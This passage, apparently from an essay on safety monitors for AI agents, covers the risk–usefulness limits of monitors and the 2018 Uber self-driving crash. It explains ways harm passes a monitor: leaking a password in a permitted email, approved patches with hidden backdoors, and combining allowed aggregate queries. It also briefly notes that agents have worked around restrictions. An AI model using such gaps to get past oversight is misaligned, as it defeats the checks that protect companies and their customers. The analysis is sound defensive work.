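If δ is 0.1 and the risk must stay at 0.01, the monitor can permit at most 11% of the genuine payments. A monitor could reach this limit if 11% of genuine emails and 1% of fake ones quoted a recent order number, and the emails were otherwise alike. If it permitted only the payments whose emails quoted an order number, its risk would be 1% and its usefulness 11%. Accepting any of the other emails would add at least as much to the risk as to the usefulness.

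Better judgement cannot overcome the limit, because the proof covers every way of turning evidence into a decision. If genuine and fake emails are equally likely and δ is 0.1, even a perfect judge guessing which kind an email is would be right only 55% of the time. If δ is zero, the monitor cannot permit genuine payments more often than fake ones. Supervisory control has a similar condition, called observability, which the two valves without sensors did not meet.

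More evidence can help, but sometimes only slowly. For sensors with a standard kind of random noise, Wan and colleagues' upper bound on δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If the bound is 0.1 for one measurement, it is 0.5 for 25. A monitor with a risk of 0.01 could then be useful at most 51% of the time. Repeating the measurement does not help if the sensors cannot register any difference between the situations.

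The company can stay safe without telling the situations apart. It could rule out the dangerous one in advance by accepting new bank details only through a secure website. The monitor could limit the agent to actions that are safe in both situations, such as leaving the invoice unpaid until its due date. It could also hand the case to a fallback, such as an employee who phones the supplier on a number already in the company's records.

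The company might also accept more risk. The 0.01 is the chance of a mistake *when the email is fake*, not the share of all payments that go wrong. If one email in a thousand is fake, a company that permits every payment loses one payment in a thousand. Some companies might prefer that to turning away most genuine requests, but fraudsters who notice that their emails work will send more.

### Harm through permitted actions

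Agents have worked around restrictions, as Anthropic reported of its own models in October 2026. But an agent doesn't need to get around the monitor if the monitor permits every step of a harmful course of action.

Gu and Zhu designed their Petri net to prevent *operational failures*, in which an action happens out of order or too often. For example, an agent might use one approval twice, or two agents might use a deployment slot that only one may use at a time. Gu and Zhu point out that the net does not prevent every password leak. The monitor blocks a leak that requires an action the workflow forbids at that stage, but if the agent is allowed to email a customer and puts the password in the text, the monitor allows it because the net represents it as an ordinary email.

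A separate text check could search for the password, and labels like CaMeL's could track it when a program copies it from a file into an email. Neither would help with the email about Tuesday, which contains no confidential text. In the AgentDojo replay, too, most attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call.

An approved patch with a hidden backdoor also gets through. The monitor checks whether somebody approved the patch, which is easier than checking whether the patch does harm, so this check protects the company only as well as its reviewers do. A second reviewer or an automatic scan may find a backdoor that the first reviewer missed, but the monitor's proof is the same either way.

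Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose a rule meant to keep individual salaries private lets an agent disclose total pay only for groups of at least ten employees. Someone asks for the total pay of a team of twelve, which is $900,000, and then for the total without the team's newest member, which is $820,000. Both answers follow the rule, but together they reveal that the newest member earns $80,000.

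To prevent this, the monitor would need a record of past questions and a rule about what their answers reveal in combination. The record would have to cover different sessions, and perhaps different people, since two colleagues could ask one question each and compare answers. The company could more simply publish fixed totals for each department and refuse all other questions. Again, the monitor can enforce this rule, but it also forbids some harmless requests. The company also has to think of the combination in advance, because the original rule would not detect it.

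### When the rules are wrong

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents involving software for nearly 40 years, writes in the Communications of the ACM column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* that virtually all of them stem from unsafe requirements. Of the hundreds she has examined, none happened because programmers made a mistake in implementing correct, complete and safe requirements.

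A monitor's rules can fail when a company reuses them in a setting they weren't written for. For example, a refund limit of 6,000 written for yen would let an agent pay out $6,000 in the company's American shop. Reused software caused a similar failure in the European rocket Ariane 5. The software, which tracked the rocket's movement, had been safe in Ariane 4, but in Ariane 5 it led to an explosion and the loss of the rocket's payload.

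Leveson also describes how a controller can act wrongly because its information about the world is false. Software that mistakenly registers a stall during normal flight may perform a stall recovery correctly and endanger the aircraft. A monitor has the same problem if its record contains an approval that nobody gave.

If Leveson is right, verifying a monitor removes the less important source of accidents. Testing can compare the software with its requirements but cannot show that the requirements are safe. A simulation covers only the situations its designers thought of. Formal verification shows that two formal descriptions agree, but no complex physical system has a complete formal description. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, stricter development standards do not solve the problem either, because software can meet its requirements with 100% reliability and still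 be unsafe.

Leveson's count may not apply directly to monitors for AI agents. The accidents come from fields such as aviation and spaceflight, where developers put great effort into finding programming errors. A team that writes a monitor in a few weeks may make more such errors. The count also depends on how one classifies errors. Leveson traces flaws in the program logic to inadequate requirements, and almost any fault could be described as something the requirements should have excluded. But the point about verification doesn't depend on the exact proportion.

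Companies can still find many mistakes before a rule takes effect. Take Schneider's example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, and suppose a shop applies it to customer files:

- *A conflict check* compares the rule with the others. If another rule requires the agent to read a customer's file and then email the customer, software can show that no agent could obey both.
- *Testing on past calls* shows what the rule would have blocked. Last month's records might reveal that it would have stopped every delivery notice.
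- *Review by people who know the system* can find gaps in the definitions. The rule works only if "sending a message" covers every way to send one, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. A reviewer might remember that calendar invitations also carry text to outsiders.

The shop could still miss a mistake. Suppose its ticketing software emails the customer whenever the agent saves a note, and nobody involved knows this. The rules contain no contradiction, the past calls show only saved notes, and the reviewers have no reason to ask. Schneider also suggests deducing a rule's consequences and running a prototype in various scenarios. A prototype connected to the real ticketing software might expose the problem if somebody checked the customer's inbox.

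### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

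Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | none, since it was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | vehicle, then alternately unknown and vehicle | predicted that it would stay still or drive along the next lane |
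| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | predicted that it would stay still, then that it would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle, in the car's path | recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | bicycle | sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | not recorded | the human operator took the wheel |

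Two design features explain the wrong predictions. Each time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation. The NTSB found no sensor or system failure. The software did what its designers had specified, which fits Leveson's argument.

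The one-second delay was also deliberate, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required harder braking than the system normally allowed, the system waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it did not use that braking to make the impact less severe.

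The one-second delay gave Uber's system more evidence, which is one way to improve the trade-off in Wan and colleagues' theorem, but the car travelled about 19 metres in that time. The designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS also delayed its intervention to limit false alarms. But Auto GCAS calculates how long it can wait and still pull up in time. Uber's system started a fixed delay after recognising the emergency, whether or not there was time to spare.

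The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and was something like a monitor outside Uber's planner. But the car switched this system off whenever Uber's was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one.

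Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car began emergency braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of the variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

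Adding a second safety system can therefore create a conflict if nobody has decided how the two should share the controls. The aviation standard addresses this by requiring that exactly one controller be in charge at any time. Switching off Volvo's system met that requirement, but it removed a protection that Uber's system did not fully replace.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each company's system would take priority, so both could run together. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 before the crash. Delaying emergency braking may have been unnecessary, but low-speed tests are weak evidence of how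 often the car would brake for false alarms at 45 mph.

With Volvo's braking off and its own suppressed, Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos that showed what operators were doing.

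The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of good patches from an agent is in a similar position when a malicious one arrives.
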